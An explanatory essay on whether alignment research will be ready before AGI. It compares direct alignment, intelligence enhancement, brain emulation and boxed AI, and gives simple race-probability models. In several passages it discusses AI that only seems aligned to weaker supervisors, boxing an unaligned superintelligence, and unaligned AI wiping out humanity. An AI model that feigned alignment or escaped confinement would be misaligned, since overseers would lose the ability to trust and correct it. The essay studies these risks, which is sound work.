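# Will alignment be ready before AGI, and which route to superintelligence is safest?

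## The question, and the four routes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a capable person can. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people in general, want. Building a superintelligence and aligning it are separate achievements, and nobody knows whether alignment research will be ready by the time somebody can build one. Some people who doubt that it will be ready have proposed indirect routes to superintelligence, such as making people more intelligent first, copying human brains into computers first, or building the superintelligence and keeping it confined while people use it.

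Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary, so forecasts are hard to compare without knowing which definitions they use. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They see no need for an exact threshold because they treat intelligence as a continuum, using a theoretical measure that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. These definitions leave a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. A system in that gap might already do work that its makers cannot check, so alignment could become urgent well before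 superintelligence.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes two early statements of the alignment problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, wrote in 2014 that the field should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Shortly afterwards, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They added that it is not enough for a system to seem to meet this standard, and that its builders would need a theoretical understanding of why they could trust it. Older texts call this kind of superintelligence "Friendly AI". Nielsen points out that people disagree about what human values or interests are, and that a single person often has conflicting views about them. The phrase "what its makers, or people in general, want" obscures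 that disagreement, which would matter a great deal if the makers and everybody else wanted different things.

### Why it is a race

Suppose people first become able to build a superintelligence in year C and first know how to align one in year A. An unsafe superintelligence is possible from year C, but a safe one requires both capability and alignment, so it is possible only from the later of the two years. If A comes first, the remaining task is to make sure builders use what researchers have found. If C comes first, the only superintelligence anyone can build for the next A − C years is an unaligned one, and everyone able to build it has to refrain for that whole time.

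Refraining probably gets harder the longer the gap lasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. This estimate extrapolates from recent trends and applies to running existing systems, but they estimate a similar pace for training, with algorithms alone improving efficiency about threefold a year. Nielsen similarly observes that small teams with limited resources can often outdo a frontier system a few years after its release. An agreement among the handful of organisations that could build a superintelligence in year C might therefore cover only a fraction of those that could build one six years later.

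The asymmetry is nearly true by definition, and we can't tell from it alone how long the gap will be. Russell gave a reason to think it might be short. Even relatively unintelligent systems that work among people have to respect human values to be useful, so alignment would be an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion. On this view, ordinary engineering keeps A close behind C. Soares and Fallenstein raised a doubt about this. Engineers working with systems weaker than themselves learn how to make a system that seems aligned to them, and the same methods may fail on a system that understands more than its supervisors do. Much of the disagreement over routes is about which of these views is closer to the truth.

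Two further points complicate what "safe" can mean. Nielsen notes that aligning one system does not align the systems that rivals or enemies build, so either the knowledge has to spread or the first aligned superintelligence has to be able to protect people from later unaligned ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity loses everything if alignment fails and can leave every other problem to AI if it succeeds. Alignment is necessary on either view, but if the paper is right, a route could deliver an aligned superintelligence and still leave the world badly prepared for the upheaval around it.

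### The four routes

In this comparison, a route is a sequence of steps by which people might reach a safe superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use "pathway" to mean a way for capability to grow, and they describe four: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Any of these pathways could end in a superintelligence that nobody has aligned.

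Solving alignment directly means that researchers of ordinary human intelligence work out how to align a superintelligence before anyone can build one, or at the latest while AI systems are still weak enough for people to correct. This route does not require another transformative technology first, so its success depends entirely on the people available now and the time they have.

Intelligence amplification means making biological people more intelligent, for example by embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants. These people would then work on alignment, with a better chance of solving it and perhaps a clearer view of the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in an article for The Conversation, would also reform institutions, so that people become wiser collectively as well as individually.

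A whole brain emulation is a computer program that copies one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Software then traces the connections between the neurons, and a large computer runs the resulting map together with models of how each type of neuron works. This would take very sophisticated technology but, he thinks, no deep theoretical breakthrough. The emulated people could then work on alignment, possibly much faster than they did with biological brains.

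A boxed AI is cut off from the world except for a narrow channel, such as a screen of text. An "oracle" is a boxed AI that only answers questions. People who take this route build a superintelligence before they know how to align it and rely on the confinement to keep it harmless. They then use its answers for several purposes, including learning how to align its successors.

Advocates of amplification, emulation and boxing usually propose them as steps towards an aligned superintelligence, and hardly anyone proposes stopping there. They assume that a world in which nothing is more intelligent than a human being will not last indefinitely, because eventually somebody will build a superintelligence, unless civilisation collapses first. Bostrom writes that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines lie far beyond those of a biological brain, however much it is enhanced, so enhanced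 people could not keep up. They would bring superintelligence closer, because they would be better computer scientists, but their value is that they would be more competent to manage its arrival. An emulation runs on a computer and so escapes some of the limits of biology, but it is still a copy of a human mind, and its owner or colleagues would have the same reasons as anyone else to build something better. Boxing one system does not stop somebody else from building a superintelligence without a box.

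### Order, spillover and the step that remains

The argument for taking an indirect route rests on the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named this idea differential technological development, and Nielsen quotes the definition: "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially technologies that reduce the hazards of others. Nielsen gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. According to *Differential progress*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, because someone would probably evade a ban on anything with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single evasion could be fatal. Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans. A lock that will not stop a determined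 burglar is still worth having, and public opposition seems to have delayed some kinds of nuclear technology for a long time without any outright prohibition. In terms of the two years above, one can bring A forward, push C back, or do both.

It is harder to say which technologies are protective. Brain implants, one of the proposed means of amplification, are an awkward case. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call them obviously defensive, because they might put people on a more equal footing with AI. He has heard others call them obviously offensive, because a company or government might use them to dominate the wearer. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening because he thought it would help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put it on that list. Calling a technology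 protective is a judgement about its long-run effects, and such judgements have changed within twenty years.

Technology coupling means that progress on one technology brings another forward. Mobile phone makers, for instance, wanted small, cheap cameras, motion sensors and batteries, which soon led to hobby drones even though the phone makers had no interest in them. Coupling can defeat an attempt to choose which technology arrives first. Work towards whole brain emulation would presumably produce partial brain emulation on the way, meaning a program that reproduces some of the brain's workings but not a whole person. It might also produce brain-like AI (or neuromorphic AI), which borrows the brain's methods without copying anyone. Bostrom expects efforts at emulation to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they yield even a crude emulation. He regards brain-like AI as an undesirable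 way to reach human-level machine intelligence, since its builders could succeed without understanding what they had built. Someone who funds brain scanning in the hope of getting emulated people first may therefore get unaligned AI sooner. Bostrom also remarks that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, which would couple amplification to AI.

Enhancing or emulating people still leaves a second transition, to machine superintelligence, which carries its own risk. The first step may make people better able to manage the second, but it can also do harm. With invented numbers, suppose the world has a 90% chance of coming safely through the arrival of emulated people, and that these people then have a 60% chance of safely managing the arrival of superintelligence. The whole route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It is worth taking only if a direct attempt would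 have a lower chance of success, and only if the emulated people arrive before somebody else's AGI does.

How much an indirect route could gain also depends on whether alignment research is mostly serial or parallel. In serial research, each step depends on the one before, so adding researchers does not shorten it much. If alignment research is largely serial, a great effort in the last year before AGI would achieve little, and extra years would help more than extra staff. If most of it can run in parallel, more money and researchers could make up for a late start.

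### Where the comparison came from

The 2002 paper includes a brief remark that it might matter whether the world reaches superintelligence by emulating people or by building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a non-profit now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), compared AI with human enhancement in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, and favoured working on Friendly AI directly. In 2011 Wei Dai asked on the discussion site LessWrong in what direction people should nudge the future to give superintelligence the best chance of turning out well, and leaned towards more intelligent people first. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, started from Dai's question in a series of posts on strategy in 2012 and 2013, which included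 amplification among its subjects. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the routes their fullest treatment up to then, including a preferred order of arrival. Readers worked through the book section by section online; *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, for example, deals with hand-built algorithms and detailed copies of the brain as two routes to the same end.

The comparison matters again because AI systems now do part of the research that builds their successors. Genewein and colleagues say this process has "only just begun", and it could bring year C forward by an amount nobody can yet forecast. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A delay that long might give the slower routes time they would otherwise lack.

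## Solving alignment directly, with the researchers we have

The indirect routes also end with somebody having to align a superintelligence, so the argument for the direct route is that we should start on that problem now. Whether researchers of ordinary ability should try depends on how likely they are to succeed compared with better-equipped successors, and on how much harm they might do by trying.

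### The case for starting now

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), Yudkowsky compared strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Halting a technology everywhere tends to require unanimity, because a single defector can undo the halt. Slowing one down takes a majority of voters or governments, and usually decades of campaigning. Speeding one up takes only enough talent, will and money in one place, and he thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to change politics globally. People can speed up alignment research this way, since nobody has to win an election or sign a treaty first.

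He also believed that the first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself rapidly, would probably determine the outcome for everyone. This assumes that an unaligned AI that passed the threshold first could wipe out humanity, and that an aligned one could stop hostile AIs from appearing or from harming people. If both assumptions hold, one project getting alignment right once would protect everyone, but it would have to succeed on the first try and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

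Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely a sudden jump in intelligence was, though he thought it the most probable outcome. He preferred to prepare for one because an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through slow growth. This argument is only partly convincing, because AI has so far improved over years of commercial releases, with several companies close behind one another, and a method that suits a single careful project may be too slow or expensive for all of them to adopt.

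A better reason to begin early is that researchers take a long time to train. In a 2006 draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky cited the "ten-year rule" that nobody achieves outstanding performance in a field without at least ten years of effort. Alignment required knowledge from decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology and several other disciplines, and no curriculum brought it together. Money could not quickly make up for this. If a large foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to seem relevant, and the field to fill up with false solutions. He wanted multi-year grants for young researchers who had become interested on their own.

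Some people objected that nobody yet knew enough to begin. Yudkowsky replied that they should say how long they had studied before reaching that conclusion, and that a risk does not go away because people are unprepared for it. If researchers can't make progress, they need to find out as fast as possible what would let them. That seems right, but it supports enhancement as much as the direct route, since greater intelligence might be what lets them make progress.

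### The 747 and the bird

The printed chapter has little to say about enhancement. Yudkowsky granted there that success in enhancing people would make Friendly AI easier, but he doubted that enhancement was safer or easier than Friendly AI, or that anyone could reverse the order in which the two would naturally arrive. He argued the point at more length on pages 31 to 35 of the draft that Yudkowsky (2008) offers on his own website. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

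1. Building an AI from scratch may well be easier than making a human brain much more intelligent, just as building a Boeing 747 is easier than inflating a bird to that size or grafting jet engines onto it.
2. Other people will go on developing AI whether or not the Friendly AI researchers wait.
3. If AI is easier than enhancement, unsafe AI will arrive before the enhanced people do, and waiting for them could be fatal.
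4. If AI is far harder than enhancement, the enhanced people will arrive first anyway, and early work on Friendly AI will have done no harm.
5. Deliberately not working on Friendly AI could therefore help only in a small region of possibilities, and in a large region it would be either irrelevant or harmful.
6. So researchers should work on Friendly AI now.

Yudkowsky did not hold this with great confidence. He said he might change jobs if someone found a way to augment people that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter. He was not against enhancement itself. In 2002 he had offered his ideas about it to any organisation that wanted to pursue it, and the draft advises people who hope for enhanced researchers to work hard to speed up the technology. He was arguing against waiting for enhancement, and someone could accept his whole argument and still spend half of a budget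 on embryo selection.

There is a gap between the first premise and the conclusion. The comparison with aircraft concerns how hard it is to build a machine that thinks well, not how hard it is to build one whose goals also match people's. Suppose AI is the easier technology, so that year C (when somebody can first build a superintelligence) comes long before any enhanced people. Year A (when somebody first knows how to align one) could still be decades after C. In that case waiting is fatal, but working on Friendly AI fails as well. Yudkowsky could answer that a small chance is better than none, and he would be right as long as the work did no damage of its own, which is only an assumption in the fourth premise.

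### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai challenged that assumption in 2011. He thought it plausible that unsafe AI is about as hard to achieve as enhancement, and that safe AI is much harder. If so, trying to build safe AI would draw resources away from enhancement, and would in other ways make unsafe AI more likely to come first. As an example with invented numbers, suppose unsafe AI and enhancement are each thirty years away, and researchers of ordinary ability would need sixty years to build safe AI. After thirty years of direct work, they would be halfway there when somebody else built unsafe AI. If the same effort could have brought enhancement forward by ten years, enhanced people would have had a decade to work on the problem, and might have solved it if they worked fast enough.

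Dai also argued more generally that building a safe superintelligence must be at least as difficult as building an unsafe one, since a safe superintelligence is still a superintelligence. The difficulty of enhancing people does not depend on the difficulty of building AI in this way, so he concluded that enhancement was more likely to be ready in time.

The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since careful builders can win only if they start earlier, work faster, or have rivals who hold back. The conclusion is weaker, because a technology can be harder to develop than AI even if its difficulty doesn't depend on AI's. Embryo selection, for example, produces babies, who would need about twenty years to become researchers. One participant in the discussion expected economic and political forces to bring about unsafe AI within a few decades, probably too soon for enhanced people to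 help. Dai replied that Friendly AI would probably not be ready by then either.

Both men thought that unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI and that somebody would eventually build it. They disagreed about how much easier it was, and about whether people who tried to close the gap would make matters worse. Luke Muehlhauser guessed in 2013 that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they tackled the right problems and were not racing against unsafe AI. If he was right, the researchers we have could solve the problem, but humanity could still lose because they finished too late.

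### How the attempt could make things worse

The most obvious danger is that people who set out to build a safe superintelligence build an unsafe one by mistake. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that they would have been dangerous. He was well read and well-intentioned, but it took him about five years to see the problem.

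How likely a mistake is to be fatal is a separate question. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Ben Goertzel complained that he could find no clear argument for the institute's view, so he constructed one. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very rapidly, and the result will probably be a superhuman mind drawn from the great majority of possible minds, which do not fit well enough with complex and fragile human values. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, did not accept this argument. His reconstruction shows that the conclusion depends on many separate steps. A critic can deny that the improvement would be rapid, or that engineers who test and correct a system as they go are drawing a mind at random. But a builder who gives each of those two steps even odds, and accepts the rest, is left with a one-in-four chance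 of catastrophe.

Dai thought that this risk would rise and then fall as the builders' intelligence increased. People of low ability can't build a superintelligence, and people of very high ability would either build it safely or see that they should not try. He suspected that humanity was already in the range between, where the risk is greatest.

The other dangers arise even if the project never finishes anything. Its staff will have ideas about how to make AI more capable, and unless their secrecy and security are nearly perfect, those ideas (and perhaps the code) will reach builders who care less about safety. Many people are also competitive, and announcing an attempt to build a Friendly superintelligence would give some of them an extra reason to build AGI first. Dai also said that it is politically hard to campaign for slower AI development while trying to build an AI, since opponents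 can ask why the campaigners should be exempt.

The competitive danger has since become a question for governments. *Against racing to AGI* argues that major powers should not race to build AGI before their competitors, because a race would raise the risk of catastrophe and make technical safety research less likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to a company that races because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals. If it builds AGI a month sooner, its own alignment researchers have a month less, unless it gets far enough ahead to stop and wait.

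### Research useful only for safety, and research useful for both

As a remedy, Dai sorted research topics by who could use the results. Some would help only people who wanted a safe AI, such as metaethics, which asks what makes something good or right, and metaphilosophy, which asks how philosophical problems get solved. Others are "dual use" because they would help someone build an unsafe AI just as well. He counted logical uncertainty, the study of how to reason about mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, as dual use, and to a lesser extent decision theory. He asked whether Friendly AI researchers should work only on topics that help with safe AI. They could work on dual-use topics in secret, but he doubted that they would keep the secrets for long.

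Keeping to the first group leaves out most of the engineering. Even a complete theory of what is good would not explain how to make a computer program pursue it. Somebody eventually has to work on how a mind learns, plans and represents its goals, and all of that work also helps people who only want a more powerful system.

Much alignment work is dual use. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies used to teach chatbots such as ChatGPT to behave. Human raters mark a model's answers as good or bad, and training makes answers like the good ones more frequent. This makes a chatbot less likely to produce something harmful, but it also makes it much better at doing what customers ask. The chatbot is then easier to sell, which gives its makers more reason to build the next one.

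By 2022 a common defence of capability research was that it advanced alignment more than capabilities, and so did good on balance. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), disagreed. He thought two units of alignment progress were not worth one unit of capability progress, because capability progress left less time for the alignment work that had to be done in sequence. He also thought that most people at the leading laboratories who justified capability research in this way were doing more harm than good.

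Soares imagined a conscientious researcher who answers that nobody can study an artificial mind before one exists, and who promises to pause just before building one. He doubted that there would be much time at that point, for reasons that one researcher's promise does not address: several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, researchers publish their main insights before they see the danger, computer security is poor everywhere, and excited people would persuade themselves that it was fine to continue.

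Soares made an exception for some theoretical research that might also increase capabilities. He said the theorists' work was more serial and that they were more likely to keep a dangerous result to themselves. Both may be true, but he was not entirely even-handed, since he ran MIRI, an institute known for that kind of theory. One reader of his argument observed that so much depends on future events that almost anyone can conclude their own work is good on balance, a criticism that applies to both MIRI and the laboratories.

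The best reply to both Dai and Soares is that nobody can study alignment properly without working on capable systems. Abram Demski, who later worked at MIRI, made this argument in an interview in the early 2010s. Designing a safe system includes designing the system itself, so its designers need to know something about how intelligence works. If that is right, researchers can't finish the safety research before starting on capabilities. But this only justifies studying the most capable systems that exist, which outsiders can often do. People who want it to justify building a more capable system need a further argument.

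### From theory to experiment

In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped for a theory before anyone built the AI he had in mind, which would rewrite itself repeatedly while precisely preserving its goals. Its builders would have to understand it well enough to know that it would preserve them. He warned that the most powerful techniques of the day were unsuited to this. Neural networks were opaque, so users had no idea how they reached their decisions. Evolutionary methods, which breed programs by variation and selection, produced code that usually did what was asked under test conditions but might also do other things. In the printed chapter's "nightmare scenario", mature, powerful and public techniques can be combined into unaligned AI, but nobody can use them to build aligned AI without redoing thirty years of work.

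Something close to the first half of this has happened, since today's leading systems are neural networks that their makers still understand poorly. One of the main disagreements in the field now is whether the second half is also true, that nobody can align such systems without starting again. Most alignment researchers have in effect bet that it is false by working on neural networks.

The field of alignment hardly existed in 2008, when Yudkowsky found only scattered non-technical papers on it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone) traces its growth under the name of AI existential safety. The field was still small in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's alignment effort later that year, thought it plausible that there were 300 full-time technical researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning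 in general. OpenAI had about seven people working on the alignment of superhuman systems, out of some 400 staff.

According to Aschenbrenner, some of the 300 researchers still worked on theory, including Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's alignment team and was now looking for mathematical ways to reason about what a model would do. Others worked on mechanistic interpretability, taking trained networks apart to find out how they compute their answers. The companies mostly relied on human feedback. Aschenbrenner thought this worked well for the models of the time but would predictably fail once a model's output was too complicated for a person to judge. His example was a model that helps run a business and proposes a very complicated plan of actions and code. If its supervisors can't tell whether the plan breaks the law, they can't reward the model for obeying the law. The laboratories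 planned to have AI systems help with supervision and eventually with the research itself.

He found all this inadequate, yet he was optimistic. "Fundamentally, I think AI alignment is an ML [machine learning] problem," he wrote. Progress in machine learning had come from experiments and crude tricks far more often than from theory, and he expected the same of alignment. He recommended thinking about which methods might still work on a superhuman model, then trying them on present ones. He cited a technique for detecting whether a model is being honest. It does not depend on people labelling the model's statements as true or false, so it might still work where human judges fail.

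Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published a similar view a few weeks earlier. It said that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that progress on them would be hard without access to such systems.

Experiments have an advantage over theory because they can prove a researcher wrong. But in alignment, unlike in most sciences, nobody can experiment on the system that matters, one more intelligent than its supervisors, until it exists. Results from weaker systems carry over only if nothing important changes in between, and Soares and Fallenstein's doubt about systems that merely seem aligned concerns this condition.

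### MIRI gives up on being ready

MIRI had relied on theory for longer than anyone, and it lost confidence in stages. At the end of 2020 it reported that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had made less progress than it had hoped. In January 2024 it published a new strategy, saying it now thought alignment research, its own or anyone else's, was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It would still support some research, but it put policy and public communication first, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for a wider public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

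MIRI's complaint was about time, and it did not say that alignment was impossible. In 2023 Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from much the same record. He pointed out that the effort that had gone into alignment up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to align a superintelligence was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable. He thought the field needed the best machine-learning researchers and an effort as large and urgent as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

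His point about the evidence was a good one in 2023, but it gets weaker with each year of serious work that ends without a solution. *Have we already lost* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still a major, though contested, area of investment in 2024, alongside several other ambitious research programmes. It concludes that ambitious technical research has "(largely) not paid out". Meanwhile, AI has progressed so fast that coding could realistically be fully automated by 2028, which makes any plan that needed more time less likely to work. This doesn't refute the experimental approach, since the paper's conclusion concerns the ambitious programmes, and more modest methods may carry over further than MIRI expects. But the direct route now depends heavily on methods that even a supporter like Aschenbrenner thought should be the second-best plan.

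Yudkowsky has also changed his mind about the alternative, human intelligence enhancement. In 2023 he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years, and that his hope for a pause rested on enhancement working. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reports that he now suggests enhancement as a way out, perhaps the main one, provided people first manage to delay AGI for a while. In his old argument, waiting for enhanced people was fatal because of the second premise, that everyone else would keep building AI in the meantime. An enforced delay would remove that premise.

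## How to calculate the odds of a race

Yudkowsky, Dai and Soares were all arguing about whether alignment would be ready before AGI. A simple model, with inputs that are illustrations rather than forecasts, shows how their claims affect the odds.

The easiest assumption is that somebody has the same chance of building AGI in every year, however many years have already gone by without it. The waiting time then has an exponential distribution. If the wait averages 10 years, the chance is roughly 10% in the first year and, if nobody succeeds, roughly 10% again in the second. Let alignment work the same way with an average wait of 50 years, or roughly 2% a year. Write g for the average time to AGI and a for the average time to alignment. AGI then arrives at a rate of 1/g and alignment at a rate of 1/a, and the chance that alignment comes first is its share of the two rates combined:

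(1/a) / (1/a + 1/g) = g/(a + g)

With g = 10 and a = 50, this is 10/60, or 17%.

The chance that alignment comes first depends only on the ratio of a to g. If both happen twice as fast, the averages fall to 25 and 5 years and the chance is still 17%, though the race ends sooner. Halving a alone raises the chance to 10/35, or 29%, and so does doubling g alone. For even odds, alignment would have to go five times as fast, or AGI would have to take five times as long.

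An average wait of 10 years for AGI allows for a wide range of dates. AGI would arrive within seven years half the time, but about one time in seven it would take more than twenty. These late arrivals account for over a third of alignment's 17% chance of being ready first. The slower side wins mostly by luck, so anything that makes the two dates more predictable lowers its chances.

### Work that has to happen in order

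Assuming a constant yearly chance of success makes sense for a problem that one good idea could solve at any moment. The assumption is a poor fit for a long research programme, because it implies that after thirty years of work, researchers are no closer to finishing than when they started.

A better model divides alignment into n stages that average m years each, and each stage must be finished before the next can begin. The first stage finishes before AGI with probability g/(m + g). If it does, AGI has not yet arrived and its yearly chance is unchanged, so the second stage has the same odds. Every stage must finish before AGI, so the chance that alignment is ready in time is (g/(m + g)) to the power n. Work that averages 50 years in total has an 8% chance if it is split into two stages of 25 years, and a 3% chance if it is split into five stages of 10 years. The chance falls because more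 stages have to go unusually fast for the whole project to finish early. If the work took exactly 50 years, the chance would be 0.7%.

Soares used different numbers to make a similar point. Suppose alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AGI forward by two years is then fatal because the 25-year pieces won't be finished, even if the same work also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

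Soares gave several reasons why more money and people would not shorten the long pieces. Some advances seem to require one person to spend years rebuilding a field's basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Fields also grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing those concepts can take a new generation who know the techniques but are not attached to the old ideas. If alignment needed three such replacements, five years of frantic work by a large field would not be enough. Soares also found that alignment researchers don't "stack". Each skilled newcomer tends to set off in a new direction, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. He had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to work on the same programme, and none had worked.

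Some alignment work divides easily. For example, thousands of people could observe how a trained system behaves, and Soares thought that work close to observation was generally more parallel than theory. If one of the model's two 25-year stages is parallel and the other serial, doubling the staff halves the parallel stage and raises the chance from 8% to 13%. Unlimited staff would finish the parallel stage at once, but this raises the chance only to 29%, because the serial stage still takes 25 years.

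A reader of Soares's argument replied that hardly any work scales in proportion to the number of workers, and that designing chips, building data centres and building an unaligned AGI are no exceptions. The objection is fair because the race depends on how serial alignment is compared with AGI, and Soares mostly described one side. If AGI also needs several stages in order, its date becomes more predictable too, but it is less likely to arrive early.

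Counting stages can also mislead. In a 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky warned that people can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps that supposedly have to happen first. Someone could have done this with the moon landing by listing some unnecessary steps and leaving out other ways of getting there. People can make the same mistake with this formula. A pessimist who adds a sixth 10-year stage cuts the chance to 1.6%, and an optimist who finds a way around two of the five raises it to 12.5%.

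### When everything speeds up

That discussion was about economic growth. In *Do Earths with Slower Economic Growth Have a Better Chance* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that growth helps unsafe AI more than Friendly AI. Unsafe AI can be pieced together from many people's work and benefits more from sheer computing power, while Friendly AI depends more on insights that build on one another. He would therefore have preferred unsafe AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He asked whether a good person should pass up chances to speed up growth. He did not propose wrecking the economy, and he thought that deliberate attempts to slow it would probably have very small effects and might be risky.

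Suppose each of the two stages takes 25 years, and faster growth halves the time to AGI and the length of the parallel stage but leaves the serial stage unchanged. The chance falls from 8% to (5/17.5) × (5/30), or just under 5%. If growth halves the serial stage as well, the chance stays at 8%. As one commenter pointed out, slowing all work equally only postpones the result. Others doubted that the serial stage was so rigid, since institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that one person would otherwise do in sequence. Another commenter noted that chip research already had plenty of money and Friendly AI research had very little, so extra wealth might do more for Friendly AI.

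*Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues, contrary to Yudkowsky, that economic growth would help the more serial project. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, without handing the work over to a beginner halfway through. This is right about anything that frees a researcher's time, such as a faster commute. But if an insight requires years of thought, freeing an hour a day shortens that time only modestly, while AGI builders gain both the hour and more powerful computers.

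Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a more general case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that accelerating all technology equally tends to reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. The race formula includes neither effect, since it assumes that all the danger comes when AGI arrives and that nobody is at risk while waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing it. In a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that merely bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk from those experiments unchanged, but that it can rise if crowding them together makes each one more dangerous. The argument about time is therefore little reassurance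 to someone who expects most of the danger to come from the first AGI, though the argument about wealth might still apply.

### What a guaranteed delay is worth

Suppose people could make sure that nobody built AGI for d years, while alignment research went on as before. Alignment now loses only if two things happen. Researchers fail to finish during the delay, which has probability e^(−d/a), and they then lose the ordinary race that follows, which has probability a/(a + g). The chance that alignment comes first is therefore

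1 − e^(−d/a) × a/(a + g)

For d = 10, alignment's chance of coming first is 1 − 0.82 × 0.83, or 32%, and AGI takes 20 years on average. If AGI took 20 years on average with no guaranteed delay, the chance would be only 29%, because AGI could still arrive in the first few years. Raising the chance to 50% would require a guaranteed delay of about 26 years.

The same ten years have a different effect when the work is serial:

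| How the 50 years of alignment work divide | No delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| One stage of 50 years | 17% | 32% |
| Two stages of 25 years | 8% | 19% |
| Five stages of 10 years | 3% | 8% |

The delay nearly doubles the chance when there is one stage and multiplies it by 2.7 when there are five. In this sense Soares is right that time matters more when work is serial. But the gain shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5, so a ten-year delay could be the best option available and still leave alignment very unlikely to be ready before AGI.

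All these figures assume that alignment research can use the extra years. If Demski is right that the research depends on capable systems, freezing AI at its present level might slow alignment as well. If the freeze stopped alignment research completely, the chance would go back to 17%.

### When both depend on the same discoveries

So far we have treated the two dates as independent, meaning that learning one would not help us predict the other. They are unlikely to be independent, because the same discoveries or obstacles probably affect both.

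Some obstacles lengthen both times in proportion. If computing power turns out to be much scarcer than expected and everything takes three times as long, the odds don't change. But a shared first step lowers alignment's odds. Suppose that neither project can get far without a breakthrough in understanding intelligence, which takes 8 years on average. AGI then needs 2 more years on average and alignment needs 42 more. The totals still average 10 and 50 years, but alignment can no longer finish while AGI still needs the breakthrough, so its probability of winning is 2/44, or less than 5%.

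A single discovery might also complete both alignment and AGI. If such a discovery has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and the separate chances are reduced so that the average waits remain 10 years for AGI and 50 for alignment, then alignment comes strictly first 9% of the time and both arrive together another 9%. If the people who make this discovery use both halves of it, alignment is ready in time in 18% of cases, slightly more than before. Russell's hope that alignment will be an ordinary part of building useful AI depends on a link of this kind, but it requires AGI to be hard to build without the discovery that also aligns it. Correlation alone doesn't ensure that, and in this example people usually build AGI without the shared discovery.

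### Alignment may never be "solved"

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected to asking whether people will solve alignment in time. He compared it to asking whether people will solve "the rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the moon, when what matters is whether the rocket gets there. Engineers could reach the moon without a general theory, and a good theory wouldn't guarantee success. He also wasn't sure the question should be about the first AGI. He thought it might make more sense to ask what share of the resources controlled by AI systems ends up serving human purposes.

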